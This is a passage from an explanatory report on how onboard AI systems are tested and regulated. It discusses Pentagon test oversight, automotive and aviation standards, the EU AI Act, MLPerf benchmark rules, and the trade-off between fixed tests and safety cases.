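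The few AI projects that the National Academies committee knew of in major Air Force programs had bypassed the usual process because the Air Force added the AI after the main system was already in use. The committee also found that Air Force platforms carry so many different computers that fitting AI chips to them takes custom work each time. It recommended using fewer modular configurations, partly to reduce testing. This could save a great deal of work for 8-bit models, since the same file can give different answers on each type of chip.

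The 2024 manual fills part of this gap in principle. It was issued by the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 as an independent check on the tests that the armed services run themselves. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46. He argued that some of its work was redundant and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

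The cut left the rules in place, but they depend on this office. It approves departures from the manual for the programs it oversees, and under the weapons directive it decides when a new operating state, such as a new search mode, needs extra tests. With half the staff, the office will presumably have to oversee fewer programs or examine each one less closely.

The department also wants to buy autonomous systems faster. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 30, 2026, that plans for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027. A small office will try a purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

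Rapid testing can be good, because replaying saved frames on a new build takes hours and frequent short tests suit software that changes every month. The bill's arrangement is riskier, because a command whose purpose is to field robots would also judge whether they are ready. This conflict of interest isn't new, since the armed services already test their own weapons, but it makes a well-staffed independent office more important.

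### Standards and ratings for road vehicles

ISO 26262, a long-standing standard for carmakers, covers faults such as a broken chip or a software error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with cases where everything works as designed but the car still does something dangerous, for example because the sun blinds its camera.

The standard divides driving situations into four groups, by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer first looks for triggering conditions, such as glare, that could lead to dangerous behavior. It then improves the system or restricts its use, and tests the system in the known hazardous situations. It also has to search for unknown hazardous situations, for instance by driving long distances on public roads, and keep watching for them after the car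 goes on sale.

No number in the standard defines an acceptable risk. The manufacturer sets one and justifies it, and can then work out a test target with a relation of this form:

acceptable rate of severe harm = rate of dangerous behavior × chance that someone is exposed × chance that they can't avoid the harm × chance that the harm is severe.

In this made-up example, a manufacturer accepts one severe injury per 100 million hours of driving from unnecessary hard braking. Another car is close behind in 1 case out of 10, its driver fails to stop in 1 of 100 such cases, and 1 collision in 10 causes a severe injury. That makes one severe injury per 10,000 unnecessary stops, so the car may brake unnecessarily at most once per 10,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 hours without an unnecessary stop would support the claim that it stays within this limit. Proving the injury rate directly would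 take 300 million hours without an injury.

This makes testing practical, but the result depends on the estimates as much as on how the car drives. If following drivers fail to stop in 1 case out of 10, the car is allowed to brake unnecessarily only once in 100,000 hours, and the test has to be ten times as long. An assessor should therefore check where the estimates came from.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same approach to AI in vehicles. It calls for a documented argument that the AI is safe enough, supported by evidence about the training data, the model's development, the tests and later monitoring. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among experts than a full international standard. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them.

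Euro NCAP tests production cars, so its results reflect the compiled model, the chip and the camera. Test drivers and robots run each car towards dummies and imitation vehicles at set speeds, and the car earns points based on the results. The 2026 protocols also vary the conditions of the standard test, through what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers, so a car that handles only the standard test should score lower than one that also handles the variations.

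Track tests still cover only the variations in the protocol, so they could miss a problem like the reflective strips in the IIHS tests. A carmaker can also change the software after the rating, and Euro NCAP doesn't repeat its tests for every update.

### EASA's proposal for aviation

Testing alone can't show that equipment meets aviation's limits on failure rates. On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with the 3/n rule would take 3 billion hours without one. Regulators therefore also judge how engineers developed and checked the equipment.

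EASA wants to extend this method to machine learning. It published a proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. It is a draft and has no legal force. If adopted, the detailed specifications would describe a way of complying that EASA accepts, but they would not be law, and an applicant could propose another way.

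Guidance that EASA published in 2024 distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the converted version that runs on the aircraft. The applicant first tests the trained model. It then records each step of the conversion, including any pruning or quantization, and identifies how the aircraft's hardware and software differ from the development computer's. Finally, it tests the inference model for accuracy, stability and robustness.

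This rule closely matches the sequence of tests that isolates conversion losses, and it describes that sequence in more detail than any other rule in the table. Following it would reveal a compiler that ignores the quantization scales, but it can't make a weak model like Dario and colleagues' runway detector good enough to fly.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These systems must perform consistently throughout their lives and cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example with a backup. The provider must give the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it in the instructions for use.

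Another article requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. A provider therefore can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results, but it can still set a low one. For most of the uses on the law's high-risk list, providers also assess their own compliance.

The provider's technical documentation must describe the hardware the system is meant to run on, and the instructions for use must state the computing resources it needs. The law doesn't explicitly require accuracy tests on that hardware, and it doesn't mention quantization. The duty applies to the system as sold, so a score for the uncompressed model arguably describes the wrong product. But a provider could publish such a score without realizing this, and Article 15 doesn't require inspectors to ask which build produced it. A substantial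 modification requires a new assessment, but the provider has to judge whether a new compiler or camera counts as one.

Many of the onboard systems in the earlier examples fall outside these duties. The Act excludes military AI. Cars, aircraft and many drones have their own EU safety laws, which legislators are supposed to bring into line with the Act over time. Article 15 applies directly to other devices, such as a camera that identifies people in public by their faces.

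An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

### What an MLPerf score can support

MLPerf's rules make speed comparisons between chips fair. In the main division, every entrant runs the same model on the same test data and has to reach a minimum accuracy. Entrants may choose the chip, the compiler and, within limits, the numerical precision.

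An early version of MLPerf Mobile, the benchmark for phones, used an image classifier that scored 76.19% in FP32 and required each phone to keep 98% of that score, or about 74.7%. A phone that lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy through quantization could therefore publish its speed alongside one that had lost nothing, and the speed ranking did not account for the difference.

The test conditions are also mild. The rules for phones called for a room at 20–25 °C and allowed up to five minutes between tests for the phone to cool. These conditions make the results easier to reproduce, but they hide how much a sealed device might slow down in the sun. In MLPerf Tiny, the version for microcontrollers, another computer sends the device prepared test data, so the test doesn't cover the camera or microphone. MLPerf Automotive uses computer-generated street scenes for some of its tasks.

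A buyer can use these scores to rule out chips that are too slow for the benchmark model, because a chip is unlikely to be much faster in a product than in its maker's tuned entry. The scores don't show how fast the buyer's model will run, since it may contain operations the chip can't handle, as DETR did in Shin's tests. They also provide no evidence about accuracy in the field.

### Fixed tests or safety arguments

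Regulators can prescribe a test that every product must pass, or they can ask each developer to argue that its product is safe and have an assessor judge the argument.

Fixed tests are easier to enforce. An inspector can see that a car hit a dummy without understanding the model, and a developer can't explain the result away. Because every product takes the same test, buyers can compare them and makers compete on the results, as carmakers have done with braking at night.

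A fixed test covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and developers learn to pass it. Any threshold it sets also has to suit every product. A required mAP of 50 would be too strict for a wildlife camera and far too lenient for a weapon. CNAS (2025) makes the related point that technical measures of military AI may not correlate directly with its performance in operation.

A safety argument can address the hazards particular to one system. For the quarry drone, the developer might claim that it misses no more than 5% of people in clear weather, and support this with 290 flights. The further claim that the crew never relies on it in dust would need different evidence, such as the marker post and the flight records. The assessor can then ask what happens if dust arrives during a flight, which no general test would cover.

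The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Specialists had completed the Royal Air Force's safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

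Some rules combine audits with tests. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that steer themselves in their lane without constant attention from the driver, the authorities audit the manufacturer's safety evidence, and the car must also pass set tests.

That combination would suit onboard AI well. For almost any device, it makes sense to compare the deployed build with the reference model on the same saved frames and to time the build while the device is hot and busy, so regulators could prescribe both tests without knowing what the device is for. The acceptable number of misses depends on what the system replaces and who gets hurt, so the developer has to justify it and an assessor has to be able to reject it.

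Of the binding rules, the Pentagon's manual comes closest to requiring the first comparison. It tells testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion, but to require the comparison it would have to tell them to measure those effects on the operational hardware.
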